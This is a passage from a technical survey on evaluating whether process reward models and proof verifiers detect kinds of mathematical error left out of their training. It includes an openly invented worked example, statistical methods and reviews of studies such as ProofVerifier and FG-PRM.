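The detection rates in this table are invented. Each family has 200 flawed test proofs, and every verifier has a false-rejection rate of 10%.

| Held-out family | Base | Held-out | Full-training | Transfer ratio | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation slips | 60% | 78% | 84% | 0.75 | 0.45 to 1.05 |
| Unjustified steps | 40% | 52% | 64% | 0.50 | 0.15 to 0.85 |
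| Circular arguments | 50% | 56% | 80% | 0.20 | −0.10 to 0.50 |
| Misapplied lemmas | 35% | 33% | 60% | −0.08 | −0.47 to 0.31 |

For calculation slips, the held-out verifier gains 18 points and the full-training verifier gains 24, so the ratio is 18/24 = 0.75. The intervals are approximate and treat the three verifiers' results as independent.

The mean ratio of 0.34, or about a third of the benefit of training, is a poor summary of these results because the families differ so much. Most of the benefit carries over to calculation slips when they are held out, but none carries over to misapplied lemmas, even though the full-training verifier shows that the model can learn to catch many more of them. A verifier with a ratio of 0.34 in every family would have the same mean, so the evaluator should report each family separately and draw attention to the lowest.

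The negative ratio isn't evidence of harm, though, because the held-out verifier caught only four fewer misapplied lemmas than the base verifier (66 versus 70).

The result for circular arguments is also uncertain. The standard error of the 6-point gain is

√(0.50 × 0.50/200 + 0.56 × 0.44/200) ≈ 0.050

or about 5 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −4 to +16 points. Training on the other families might have slightly reduced detection of circular arguments, or it might have delivered more than half of the 30-point gain from full training.

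### How many proofs a small gain needs

That interval assumes that each verifier judged a different sample of proofs. If both judged the same 200, the evaluator can compare them proof by proof. The base verifier caught 100 circular arguments and the held-out verifier caught 112. Suppose the held-out verifier caught 20 that the base verifier missed, and missed 8 that the base verifier caught. With *b* = 20, *c* = 8 and *n* = 200, the standard error is

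√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n* ≈ 0.026

The interval narrows to about 1 to 11 points because the verifiers agreed on the other 172 proofs, which add little uncertainty to the comparison. If the verdicts were unrelated, the verifiers would disagree on about 100 proofs and pairing would not narrow the interval.

The number of flawed proofs needed to detect a difference *δ* is roughly

*n* ≈ 7.85 × *v*/*δ*²

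where *v* measures how much the comparison varies from proof to proof. The constant gives an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. For separate samples, *v* is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) for the two detection rates. Distinguishing 50% from 55% then requires about 1,560 flawed proofs for each verifier. For paired samples, *v* is the share of proofs on which the verifiers disagree, minus *δ*². If they disagree on 14%, as in the example, about 430 proofs are enough.

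These figures are minimums because test proofs are often related. Four flawed versions of one solution provide less information than flawed versions of four different solutions. Mazaheri and Mazaheri paired 465 test solutions with only 50 earlier exchanges, so they calculated their intervals by resampling whole groups of solutions that shared an exchange. An evaluator of proof verifiers can do the same with groups of proofs that share a problem.

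Testing several families also makes a false positive more likely. With four independent tests at the 5% level and no real differences, there is a 19% chance that at least one will look significant. The evaluator should correct for this, and should also report results for each training seed because these intervals don't include variation between training runs.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

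A verifier can reject a flawed proof without finding its error, and this probably happens sometimes with any verifier that also rejects some correct proofs. Suppose a verifier raises mistaken objections to 10% of proofs, whether or not they contain a real error. If it rejects 33% of proofs that misapply a lemma, it has found the real error in only about 26% of all such proofs. In the other 7%, it missed the real error and objected to something else.

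For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong and colleagues checked verifiers' reasons against expert annotations of 888 model-written proofs. A second model, gpt-oss-120b, compares the verifier's analysis with the experts' record of fatal and recoverable errors. An objection counts as a match only if it concerns the same step, gives essentially the same reason and has support in the text of the proof. For a proof with a fatal error, the scores are:

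| Result | Score |
|---|---|
| Finds the fatal error and all earlier recoverable errors, with no significant false objections | 1 |
| Finds the fatal error but misses some recoverable errors or adds a few minor false objections | 0.75 |
| Rejects the proof but misses the fatal error, or makes many or serious false objections | 0.5 |
| Accepts the proof | 0 |

Checking the reasons as well as the verdict lowered the average detection rate across 11 models by 12.3 points and the average balanced F1 by 9.0 points. The drop in detection ranged from 2.9 points for Claude Opus 4.8 to 20.2 for GPT-5.5 at its "high" reasoning setting. Kong and colleagues conclude that scoring only the verdict substantially overestimates models' ability to verify proofs.

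A verifier that misses the fatal error in a flawed proof can still get half credit, and one that finds it can lose a quarter of a point for missing something minor. The 12.3-point fall therefore isn't the share of flawed proofs that verifiers rejected for the wrong reason. That share would be about 25% if the whole fall came from half-credit cases, and lower if some came from smaller omissions.

A stricter score would suit a held-out test better. It would credit the verifier only for finding the error that puts the proof in the held-out family, though the verifier wouldn't have to name the family. For a proof that applies Rolle's theorem to |*x*|, "the function has no derivative at 0" should count. "This step needs more justification" is too vague, because a verifier trained on unjustified steps might write that about any theorem. The evaluator should count vague objections separately, and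 whoever grades the reasons shouldn't know which verifier wrote them.

Checking a verifier's reasons for rejection doesn't remove the need to match false-rejection rates. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models audit restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. The models rejected over 99% of the faulty recommendations, and in 98% of those rejections they named the requirement the restaurant failed to meet. Yet one model's false-rejection rate rose from 58% to 96% as the account accompanying each recommendation became more detailed, by which point it was rejecting almost all the sound recommendations too.

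### Locating the error

A PRM produces scores without reasons, so the closest substitute for checking its reasons is checking whether it flags the right step. A verifier is much less likely to pass this check by chance. One that rejected 40% of nine-step proofs at random and picked a random step in each would locate the error only about 4% of the time.

The location score can depend on how the evaluator asks the verifier to locate the error. Pandit and colleagues compared asking directly for the first wrong step with asking for a verdict on every step and taking the first rejection. The second method raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's balanced F1 from 52.5 to 62.8 but lowered ByteDance Seed-OSS-36B's from 45.2 to 33.6. The evaluator should choose one method using the seen families and use it for every verifier.

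A stricter threshold can also improve error detection while making error location less accurate. If a PRM gives a low score to a correct step 2 and a lower score to the error in step 5, a strict threshold flags step 2 first. The evaluator should therefore calculate both the detection and location rates at the threshold already set on valid proofs.

Some errors have more than one acceptable location. In a circular argument where two lines support each other, either line could be the faulty one. For an unjustified step, a verifier might reasonably flag the line that first states the claim or the line that first uses it. The evaluator therefore needs to list the acceptable lines before looking at the verifier's output. A verifier may still flag an acceptable line for the wrong reason, so the evaluator should check both the line and the stated reason when the verifier is generative.

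### What different result patterns could mean

Once the scores are comparable, several explanations may still fit the same pattern across families.

| Pattern | Possible explanations | Next experiment |
|---|---|---|
| High ratios in every family | The verifier checks validity in general, recognises edited text or trained on unlabelled examples of the held-out errors. | Test on natural errors and on valid proofs with harmless edits. Have someone search the training proofs for the held-out family. |
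| High ratios only when a similar family stays in training | The families require the same skill, share wording or have unreliable labels. | Have two people relabel a sample independently. If the labels hold up, remove both families together and test each one. |
| Ratios near zero, despite large full-training gains | The verifier learned separate cues for each family, had too little training data or can recognise the error but doesn't look for it. | Compare with the random-removal verifier. Then point out the faulty step and ask whether it is an error. |
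| Detection below the base verifier | Training weakened an existing ability, the false-rejection rates don't match or the difference is due to chance. | Recheck the false-rejection rates and repeat with more proofs and seeds. If the loss remains, use the single-family runs to find which training errors cause it. |

Pointing out the faulty step tests whether a verifier can recognise an error without having to find it. Nie and colleagues found a large difference between finding and recognising errors in research-level proofs. They measured how often gpt-oss-120b gave a higher score to a random flawed case than to a random sound one, where 50% is chance. It did so 68% of the time when judging whole solutions and 90% when judging whether a particular proposed error was real and serious. These are different tasks, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a verifier may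 miss errors it could recognise.

In the worked example, misapplied lemmas have a ratio near zero and a large full-training gain. If the held-out verifier recognised most of these errors once someone pointed them out, it would need to get better at finding them. The evaluator should also suggest errors in steps where the lemma's conditions do hold, because a verifier that agrees with every suggestion would otherwise pass the test without checking any conditions.

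## Evidence from step-level verifiers

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a step-level verifier catches a kind of error that was left out of its training. The closest experiments changed something else between training and testing, usually the subject or difficulty of the problems. The test errors were also rarely sorted by family, so it is hard to tell which kinds the verifiers learned to catch.

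Four studies come closest to leave-one-error-family-out evaluation, and the table lists them from closest to most distant. Li, Luo and Du (2024), in *FG-PRM*, removed one error type at a time from a set of detectors. Chi and Wang trained on errors in symbolic logic and tested on mathematics. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, did something similar with errors that formal verification tools had found. Zhao and colleagues trained on one reasoning task and tested on another.

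| Study | What training left out | What the researchers measured | Did the kind of error change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | One error type, by removing its detector | Accuracy of the answers selected | Yes, but they did not measure detection of the missing type |
| Chi and Wang | Mathematics | Location of the first error | Probably, since the training errors involved no arithmetic |
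| Kamoi and colleagues | Mathematics in ordinary language | Ranking of correct and incorrect steps | Only partly, since training included arithmetic errors |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two of three reasoning tasks | Ranking of correct and incorrect steps | Unknown, because task and errors changed together |

### Removing one error detector

Li and colleagues defined six types of error: calculation errors, false facts, fabricated facts, contradictions of earlier steps, misread problem details and ignored instructions. They had Llama-3-70B inject each type into correct solutions and trained one detector per type. They scored each solution by combining all six detectors' scores for its steps, and used the combined score to pick the best of 64 solutions to each problem. They then repeated the scoring and selection with one detector left out.

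| Detector removed | GSM8K (grade-school problems) | MATH (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 58% |
| Calculation errors | 89% | 53% |
| Contradictions of earlier steps | 90% | 54% |
| Misread problem details | 90% | 55% |
| False facts | 90% | 55% |
| Fabricated facts | 91% | 56% |
| Ignored instructions | 92% | 56% |

Choosing the most common of the 64 answers, without any detector, gives 88% on GSM8K and 48% on MATH. Removing the calculation detector therefore loses four of the five points gained over this baseline on GSM8K and five of the ten gained on MATH.

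Removing a detector can't measure transfer, although it resembles a held-out test, because each remaining detector was trained to report only its own type of error. One that ignores a calculation slip may be working as trained. The accuracy of the selected answers also doesn't show which errors the detectors caught. A solution with a calculation slip might rank low because it also contradicts itself, even if no detector noticed the slip.

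The same data could support a direct test. Li and colleagues also trained a single PRM on all six types, with each step labelled only as right or wrong. Someone could retrain that PRM on five types and measure its detection rate on the sixth.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) also separates kinds of error, injecting exactly one calculation or reasoning error into the first step of a solution. But it trains models to reach the right answer despite the error, and a model could do that by starting again without judging the faulty step.

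### From symbolic logic to mathematics

The training data that Chi and Wang generated contains 11 types of error, such as treating "or" as "and" or using an implication backwards. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on it and tested the resulting PRM on the four sets of mathematical solutions in *ProcessBench*. The balanced F1 scores were:

| Problems | Before training | 5,000 examples | 20,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
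| GSM8K | 3.8 | 18.0 | 21.2 |
| MATH | 3.0 | 10.3 | 21.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 5.3 | 4.1 | 18.6 |
| Omni-MATH | 4.1 | 7.9 | 16.0 |
| Average | 4.1 | 10.0 | 19.2 |

With 20,000 examples, the score rose on all four sets, although with 5,000 it fell slightly on OlympiadBench. Chi and Wang call the signal that carries over "weak but nontrivial".

The trained PRM's final balanced F1 is very low. Balanced F1 is never below the lower of the two accuracies it combines, so on every set the PRM misjudged at least 78% of either the flawed solutions or the correct ones.

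The low starting score may also make the improvement look larger than it was. A verifier that accepts almost everything scores close to zero, even if it rates incorrect steps slightly lower than correct ones. Kamoi and colleagues tested the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on *ProcessBench* and found an average AUROC of 67.4%. AUROC is the chance that a random correct step gets a higher score than a random incorrect one, so guessing gives 50%. The two studies set up the model differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the untrained model could already distinguish some errors. Part of the rise from 4.1 to 19.2 may therefore have come from a better threshold. Comparing detection rates at a fixed false-rejection rate would show how much.

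Chi and Wang also used their PRM to choose the best of eight solutions to logic problems. Average accuracy with Llama rose from 52.8% to 59.1%, compared with 57.4% when choosing the most common answer. These figures need checking because, on one benchmark, the most common answer was reportedly right for 72.0% of problems, but only 60.4% of problems had any correct answer among the eight.

Kamoi and colleagues collected errors that models made while trying to be correct. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B write solutions in formal notation, and software checked each step, assuming the earlier ones were right. Half of the 40,000 training steps came from symbolic logic and half from formal proofs of answers to grade-school word problems. Training on these steps raised average AUROC on *ProcessBench* from 67.4% to 77.3% for Llama and from 75.9% to 85.8% for Qwen.

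AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a verifier can't raise it just by rejecting more steps. This makes the result better evidence of improved judgement than Chi and Wang's F1 scores, but weaker evidence about unfamiliar errors. In one published training example, a formal proof replaces 57 + (2010 − 2022 + 2005) with 57 + 83, an ordinary calculation slip in formal notation. The verifiers may have improved on *ProcessBench* by catching the same kind of slip in ordinary language.

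Kamoi and colleagues also trained Llama on each half of the data separately, then used each version to choose the best of seven solutions. This table gives the accuracy of the chosen answers:

| Training data | GSM8K | LogicNLI (logic) | HANS (sentence inference) | Temporal (schedules) | Tracking (swapped objects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6% | 39.2% | 69.2% | 90.4% | 90.0% |
| Symbolic logic | 86.8% | 46.0% | 75.2% | 96.8% | 92.4% |
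| Formal proofs | 90.4% | 44.0% | 76.8% | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Both | 88.4% | 41.2% | 81.2% | 97.2% | 96.0% |

Training on logic alone helped with schedules but not with grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), where the trained and untrained verifiers' scores differed by two problems out of 250. A verifier may learn little about arithmetic errors from logic errors, but the untrained verifier already did well on GSM8K, so there was little room to improve. Rahman and Alsharari point out that Kamoi and colleagues don't give a theoretical explanation for why training carries over to some tasks.

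Sorting the *ProcessBench* errors by family would make both studies more informative. Chi and Wang's training data has no arithmetic errors, so a gain on calculation slips at a fixed false-rejection rate would be evidence of transfer to a new error family as well as a new subject.

### From one reasoning task to another

Zhao and colleagues built a verifier that uses how Llama 3.1 8B computed each step, not the text of the solution. For every step, they traced which internal features influenced the output and drew the connections as a graph. They summarised each graph in numbers, such as how many features were active and how densely they were connected, and trained a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the step was wrong.

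The experiment used three tasks: evaluating true-or-false (Boolean) expressions, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving GSM8K problems. The table shows AUROC for each combination of training and test task. The last row gives the best score among existing methods, which use either the model's output probabilities or its internal states.

| Trained on | Tested on Boolean | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
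|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.9% | 69.6% | 44.4% |
| Arithmetic | 61.6% | 92.5% | 57.0% |
| GSM8K | 45.8% | 55.1% | 70.2% |
| All three | 65.2% | 90.5% | 70.6% |
| Best existing method | 58.8% | 76.5% | 62.6% |

Only one of the six transfers to a new task, from arithmetic to Boolean expressions, beat the existing methods. Two scored below 50%, so the classifier tended to rank incorrect steps above correct ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the signs of error are highly specific to each task.

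The verifier trained on all three tasks nearly matched the arithmetic specialist on arithmetic and slightly outperformed the GSM8K specialist on GSM8K. On Boolean expressions, it closed only about a quarter of the gap between the best transfer result and the specialist. Only 0.2% of the Boolean steps were wrong, so the Boolean results are based on relatively few errors.

The combined training data included the test task, so the recovery isn't evidence of transfer. It does show that one classifier can learn several sets of error signs at once. In a held-out test, that classifier would be the full-training verifier.

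These results may be weak evidence about verifiers that read the text. A word problem and a Boolean expression probably activate different numbers of features even when every step is correct. A classifier could therefore fail on a new task because the normal range for this count is different, even if the errors are of the same kind.

Keeping the task fixed would avoid this. In one example, the model evaluated 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7) by multiplying 7 by 14 before adding the last 7. An evaluator could train the classifier only on wrong sums and products, then test it on order-of-operations mistakes like this one.

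### Harder problems and other subjects

*ProcessBench* found limited generalization to harder problems for several PRMs, as *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Kamoi and colleagues' results are more encouraging. All the word problems in their training data were at grade-school level, yet Llama's AUROC rose by 12.4 points on the olympiad-level Omni-MATH problems, compared with 11.2 on GSM8K.

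Li and colleagues trained detectors on either GSM8K or MATH and used them to select solutions to MATH problems. Training on GSM8K, which has easier problems, lowered accuracy by only one percentage point, compared with three for an ordinary PRM.

In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, a PRM trained on PRM800K's solutions to MATH problems outscored a prompted language model by 8 F1 points on GSM8K and 14 on the harder OlympiadBench. Evidently, a verifier trained on easier problems can still improve on harder ones. But solutions to harder problems also contain calculation slips, and none of these studies separated these slips from subtler errors.

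Transfer to other subjects is less consistent. Kamoi and colleagues used five existing PRMs, all trained on mathematics and one also on programming, to select answers in six benchmarks of sentence inference, general knowledge and everyday reasoning. In an unweighted average over the six, the two PRMs built on Llama scored 63.9% and 65.1%, compared with 62.4% for Llama without verifier training. The three built on Qwen scored 62.7% to 63.7%, slightly below the 64.0% for Qwen without verifier training.

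The PRM trained on PRM800K did particularly badly on questions about schedules, scoring 82.0% against untrained Qwen's 91.2%. Training on mathematics might have weakened its performance elsewhere. The loss could also predate verifier training, because the model's name, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, indicates that it started from a version of Qwen specialised for mathematics. Telling these explanations apart would require testing that version as the base verifier.

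The PRMs trained on formal logic and proofs averaged 67.7% with Llama and 64.9% with Qwen, each higher than any existing PRM from the same model family. A possible explanation is that formal tools give more accurate labels, but the training problems also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the labels.

### Why uneven scores don't show failed transfer

Some studies report how well a verifier detects each category of error. It is tempting to treat a low score as a failure to generalise to that category, but the score alone can't show this. Li and colleagues measured the share of errors of each type that different detectors found in their synthetic data:

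| Type of error | Claude 3 Haiku, prompted | GPT-3.5, prompted | PRM trained on human labels | Six specialised detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 99% | 92% | 62% | 64% |
| Misread problem details | 53% | 44% | 42% | 57% |
| Ignored instructions | 50% | 46% | 49% | 56% |
| Contradictions of earlier steps | 43% | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| False facts | 42% | 48% | 35% | 46% |
| Calculation errors | 33% | 54% | 54% | 55% |

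Claude 3 Haiku found three times as many fabricated facts as calculation errors, although the researchers had not trained it as a verifier on either type. The specialised detectors had trained on examples of every error type and still found between 46% and 64% of the errors. Differences this large can therefore arise even when no error type is missing from training.

Suppose a base verifier detects 75% of calculation slips and 10% of circular arguments, and training it as a PRM raises those rates to 80% and 40%. Training helped far more with circular arguments, even though the PRM still detects a smaller share of them. Whether the 30-point gain is evidence of transfer depends on how many circular arguments were in the training data. That number is unknown for most PRMs because datasets such as PRM800K don't label errors by family.

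When Li and colleagues trained a single model to identify all six error types, it predicted "no error" too often because most training steps had no errors. Its average F1 across the types was 0.450, compared with 0.499 for the separate detectors.

*PRMBENCH*, from Song and colleagues, is also limited as a test of transfer because it sorts the test errors into categories but not the training data of the PRMs it evaluates. Pala and colleagues used error categories in training, and their PathFinder-PRM outperformed, on three benchmarks, PRMs trained on similar amounts of data. This suggests that labelling the kind of error can help a verifier. But both of PathFinder-PRM's error categories were in its training data, so the result doesn't test transfer to unseen kinds of error.

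*MathDebugger* (2025) would be a useful starting point for a better test because its error labels are fairly reliable, with agreement on individual types (Fleiss' kappa) ranging from 0.69 to 0.91. It contains 2,000 flawed questions divided equally among four error types and 610 flawed answers divided among three. Skill at solving problems is a poor substitute for a base verifier's score, since models tuned for mathematics often judged solutions on this benchmark less accurately than general-purpose models from the same family.

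### Whether PRMs reward consistency instead of validity

A PRM could truly transfer to a new kind of error without checking whether each step follows. It could instead learn to detect when two lines disagree, which would expose many kinds of error.

Xu and colleagues argue for this explanation. They found that reward models did almost as well without the problem statement, and that changing the numbers in the problem or shuffling its text disrupted the scores much more than shortening it did. But changing the numbers doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. If the problem now has 12 apples and the solution still uses 10, the solution is wrong for that problem, so a verifier that checked validity should lower its score too.

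An example from Kamoi and colleagues is similarly ambiguous. A solution says that Sarah could have visited an art show from 2pm, then concludes that 11am to 2pm is the only possible time. Training lowered the verifier's score for the second statement from 0.94 to 0.06. The verifier could have checked the inference or simply detected that the two times conflict.

In an example from Li and colleagues, neither explanation works well. The problem asks for the surface area of a box with edges of 5, 7 and 11, and the solution contains these steps:

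| Step | What is wrong | Score from the combined detectors (low means an error) |
|---|---|---|
| 2(5)(7) + 2(7)(11) + 2(5)(11) = 74 + 154 + 110 = 338 | 2(5)(7) is 70, so the total should be 334 | 0.87 |
| This simplifies to 14 × 11 + 22 × 11 + 10 × 11 | This equals 506 | 0.07 |
| So the surface area is 334 | This is the right answer but follows from neither line above | 0.88 |

The detectors caught the second error, which Li and colleagues present as a success. But a verifier that checked validity should also have caught the first error, and one that only compared lines should have flagged the change from 338 to 334. One example can't establish how the detectors usually work, but it suggests they hadn't reliably learned either rule.

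*Reward Under Attack* (2026) tested two PRMs and found that changes in style that preserved the meaning barely affected their scores. This counts against the simplest version of a related idea, that PRMs reward fluent writing. The two PRMs missed different logical faults. The Qwen PRM failed to penalise solutions that didn't match the question, while the Skywork PRM had more trouble with invented reasoning. The paper suggests that PRMs may mainly recognise a style of reasoning. The difference between the two PRMs would also fit the cue hypothesis, if each had learned its own cues.

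Locating an error doesn't necessarily require checking whether a step agrees with the earlier ones or follows from them. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the words in records of AI agents' work. The classifier scored each step separately, so it couldn't make either check. It still found the labelled error in all 311 records, each time without having trained on that record. After the researchers deleted recurring phrases and retrained it, it found 306. On a larger dataset of 3,276 records, it found 92%.

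These records aren't mathematical solutions, and their wording may reveal more than a solution's would. The result is still a good reason to check for surface cues in any dataset used to test a PRM.

Chi and Wang's method can separate consistency from validity because it recomputes the later steps to agree with the injected error. In a test of 100 such solutions, Gemini 3.1 located the first error in 82.5%, GPT-5 in 57.5% and GPT-4o in 16.0%. Chi and Wang didn't test the same solutions with the later steps left unchanged, so it is unclear how much the missing contradictions mattered. An evaluator could give a PRM both versions. A PRM that relies on consistency should detect far fewer errors when the later steps agree with the mistake.

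## Evidence from proof verifiers

*ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) seems to report the closest published experiment to a held-out test on a proof verifier. Yang, Wang and colleagues retrained their verifier on proofs produced by a narrower range of prompting methods. Different methods lead to different mistakes, so this probably made some kinds of error rarer in training, but it also removed two-thirds of the data. No study seems to have removed an error family from a proof verifier's training and then tested the verifier on that family. The other evidence comes from studies of which errors verifiers miss, and from designs that should in principle work for any error.

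### ProofVerifier's training data

ProofVerifier is a set of generative verifiers with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Each reads a problem and a proof, writes an analysis and ends with a verdict. Yang and colleagues trained them by reinforcement learning, rewarding a correct verdict unless the analysis was garbled or repetitive. They had first tried training on analyses written by other models, but this made the verifier's reasoning worse.

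The training set has 20,904 proofs, mostly of olympiad and Putnam competition problems. About a third are flawed.

| How the proof came about | Typical errors | Valid | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official solution | None | 3,688 | 0 |
| A model rephrased an official solution | Small slips inside long stretches of correct reasoning | 6,394 | 825 |
| A model solved the problem from scratch | Only one direction of a two-way claim, special cases offered as a proof, invented theorems | 2,777 | 2,770 |
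| A model filled in key steps hidden from an official solution | Ignored conditions, unjustified simplifications, unanswered parts of the question | 657 | 1,653 |
| Students' work, including reworded and translated copies | Students' own mistakes | 385 | 266 |
| Refusals and empty answers | No real argument | 0 | 1,489 |

The gap-filling method is especially useful for testing error families. One problem requires a proof about any convex polygon cut up by its diagonals. The official solution explains why it is enough to consider quadrilaterals, but the model's version treats the easy case without that explanation. The error is natural because nobody asked the model to make one. The surrounding text still comes from a correct human proof, which makes the flawed version easier to compare with a valid one.

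Three other models labelled the proofs, giving five verdicts on each, and Yang and colleagues kept only proofs with unanimous verdicts. People then checked samples from 30 combinations of problem source, method and generator. They accepted 18 of these, where the models' labels agreed with human judgement 94.3% of the time on average. But if the three models all tend to miss the same kind of error, some proofs with that error will have entered the training set labelled as valid. The labels also don't record error families, so someone would have to sort about 5,500 flawed proofs before running a held-out test on this data.

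### Detection on 97 flawed proofs

The main test set contains 238 proofs of 51 problems that were not in training. Yang and colleagues sorted the 97 flawed proofs by hand into three categories. They then compared the 8-billion-parameter verifier with its base model, averaging the results over eight runs.

| Category | Proofs | Base | ProofVerifier-8B | Gain in points | Equivalent number of proofs |
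|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unjustified assumptions | 15 | 53.3% | 61.7% | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| Incomplete logic | 55 | 42.7% | 56.8% | 14.1 | 7.8 |
| Made-up conclusions | 27 | 41.3% | 55.6% | 14.3 | 3.9 |

The verifier got better at separating flawed proofs from valid ones, rather than simply rejecting more of both. The combined detection rate for the three rows rose from 44% before training to 57% after. Accuracy on the whole test set rose from 71.6% to 76.8%, which implies that the false-rejection rate barely changed, from about 9.4% to 9.7%.

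The 8.4-point gain on unjustified assumptions is very uncertain. It amounts to 10 more correct verdicts out of 120 (15 proofs, eight runs each), and a single proof that went from always missed to always caught would add 6.7 points. If each proof counted as one verdict and the two models' verdicts were independent, the 95% interval would run from about −27 to +44 points. Testing both models on the same proofs and averaging over eight runs should narrow this interval, but it would exclude zero only if the gain were nearly the same on every proof, with a standard deviation below about 15 points. The smaller gain in this category is therefore not evidence that unjustified assumptions are harder to learn.

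None of these is a held-out result, because all three kinds of error were probably in training. Yang and colleagues' examples of common training errors include ignored conditions, incomplete arguments and invented theorems. Comparing the base verifier with the full-training verifier gives the denominator of the transfer ratio for each category, but nobody has trained the held-out verifiers needed for the numerator.

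Some of the correct verdicts may also rest on poor reasons. In one problem, two players take turns writing S or O in a row of 2,000 squares, and the first to spell SOS wins. The task is to prove that the second player can always win. The flawed proof relies on her setting a trap (two S's with two empty squares between them) but doesn't show that she can always set one. ProofVerifier identifies this gap, and Yang and colleagues present the verdict as a success.

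However, its analysis also calls "trap" undefined, although the proof defines it. It then rejects the sound claim that when the number of empty squares is odd, at least one of them lies between two filled or two empty squares, and calls the odd number irrelevant. The odd number matters because if every empty square had exactly one empty neighbour, the empty squares would come in pairs and their number would be even. An evaluator who checked the reasons as well as the verdict would probably deduct marks for these errors.

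### Variety or quantity of training data

In the ablation, Yang and colleagues reduced one kind of variety at a time and trained for the same number of steps.

| Variety removed | Data kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 76.8% |
| Prompting methods | 32.2% | 69.9% |
| Problem sources | 44.0% | 72.9% |
| Generator models | 38.7% | 74.1% |

Without varied prompting methods, the trained verifier scored slightly below its untrained base, which got 71.6%. Yang and colleagues conclude that each kind of variety helps. The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, since the verifier trained on 38.7% of the data did better than the one trained on 44.0%. But the lowest score came from the smallest training set, so the amount of data could account for some of the 6.9-point drop.

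A random-removal verifier would separate the effect of less variety from that of a smaller training set. It would train on about 6,700 proofs drawn at random from every method, which is also 32.2% of the data. A score close to 77% would point to the lack of variety, and one close to 70% to the smaller training set. The random set should contain the same share of flawed proofs as the set it is compared with, because a different share could make the verifier stricter or more lenient. That share ranges from 11% for rephrased solutions to 72% for solutions with filled gaps.

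Even a clear benefit from variety wouldn't show transfer to new errors. The test set includes proofs from all the methods, so a more varied training set also resembles the test set more closely. A more informative test would leave gap-filled proofs out of training and compare the verifier with its base model on gap-filled proofs alone. This leave-one-method-out test would still differ from leaving out an error family, because a model can ignore a theorem's conditions whether it is filling a gap or writing a whole proof.

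The instructions would need to change too. The labelling models are told that the conditions of every theorem must hold and that testing special cases is not a proof. ProofVerifier's analyses follow the same four headings as the labelling instructions, so its own prompt probably contains similar hints about what to look for.

### Two verifiers with the same base

Another verifier, OPC-R1-8B, has the same base model as ProofVerifier-8B but different training data. Its developers used roughly 3,000 human-labelled proofs from the Open Proof Corpus (OPC). Yang and colleagues tested both verifiers on both corpora:

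| Verifier | OPC test set | ProofVerifier test set |
|---|---|---|
| Shared base | 70.8% | 71.6% |
| OPC-R1-8B | 82.0% | 64.6% |
| ProofVerifier-8B | 75.7% | 76.8% |

OPC-R1-8B gained 11.2 points on its own corpus and lost 7.0 on the other, while ProofVerifier-8B gained about 5 on each. One possible reason is that OPC-R1-8B learned to detect the errors common in its own corpus, and the other corpus contains different ones. But the two test sets differ in at least three other ways.

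The first difference is the share of flawed proofs, which is 63% in the OPC test set and 41% in the other, so rejecting more proofs tends to raise a verifier's score on OPC and lower it on the other set. If OPC-R1-8B had the same detection and false-rejection rates on both sets, its 82.0% on OPC would imply a score of at least 70.9% on the other set. It would score that low only if it caught every flawed proof and rejected about half of the valid ones. It actually scored 64.6%, so, sampling error aside, something besides the share of flawed proofs must also have lowered its score.

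Writing style could have a large effect. Yang and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro rewrite their test proofs in three styles while keeping the logical structure:

| Style | Base | ProofVerifier-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.6% | 76.8% |
| Textbook | 65.2% | 68.5% |
| Research article | 65.0% | 67.5% |
| Mathematics forum | 56.7% | 58.2% |

Every rewrite lowered both models' scores by at least 6 points, about as much as OPC-R1-8B lost relative to its base. The benefit of training also shrank from 5.2 points to between 1.5 and 3.3, so some of what ProofVerifier learned may depend on familiar wording. The forum result is harder to interpret because forum proofs are brief and assume more knowledge. Shortening a valid proof could remove a step that a strict grader would require, making the proof's label wrong.

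Labelling standards also differ between corpora. ProofVerifier's labelling instructions allow minor omissions but not answers that could be simplified. For ProofBench, another outside test set, Yang and colleagues counted a proof as valid only if it had full marks. Pandit and colleagues mark a step as wrong whenever it builds on an earlier mistake, even if the step itself follows logically. The same proof could therefore be labelled valid in one corpus and flawed in another, and a verifier that had learned one standard well would be less accurate under the other. Different standards don't necessarily prevent transfer, though, since ProofVerifier-8B raised accuracy on ProofBench from 59.3% to 67.5%.

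We can't tell from these results how much of OPC-R1-8B's loss came from unfamiliar errors. To find out, one group of experts could relabel a sample from each corpus under a single standard and sort the flawed proofs by error family. The evaluator could then compare both verifiers with their shared base model on each family, at the same false-rejection rate. ProofVerifier has an advantage on its own test set in any case, because the proofs come from the same sources, methods and generators as its training data.

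### Errors that strong verifiers miss

Kong and colleagues compared the errors in two models' proofs with the errors those models missed as verifiers, using the four error groups in their taxonomy. One of the models, GPT-5.5, ran at its highest reasoning setting. Kong and colleagues had not trained either model in this comparison as a verifier.

| Error group | In GPT-5.5's own failed proofs | Missed by GPT-5.5 | Missed by Intern-S2-Preview-35B |
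|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | 41 | 11 | 34 |
| Assumption | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| Reasoning | 26 | 74 | 152 |
| Structure | 2 | 25 | 59 |
| Other | 13 | 1 | 1 |
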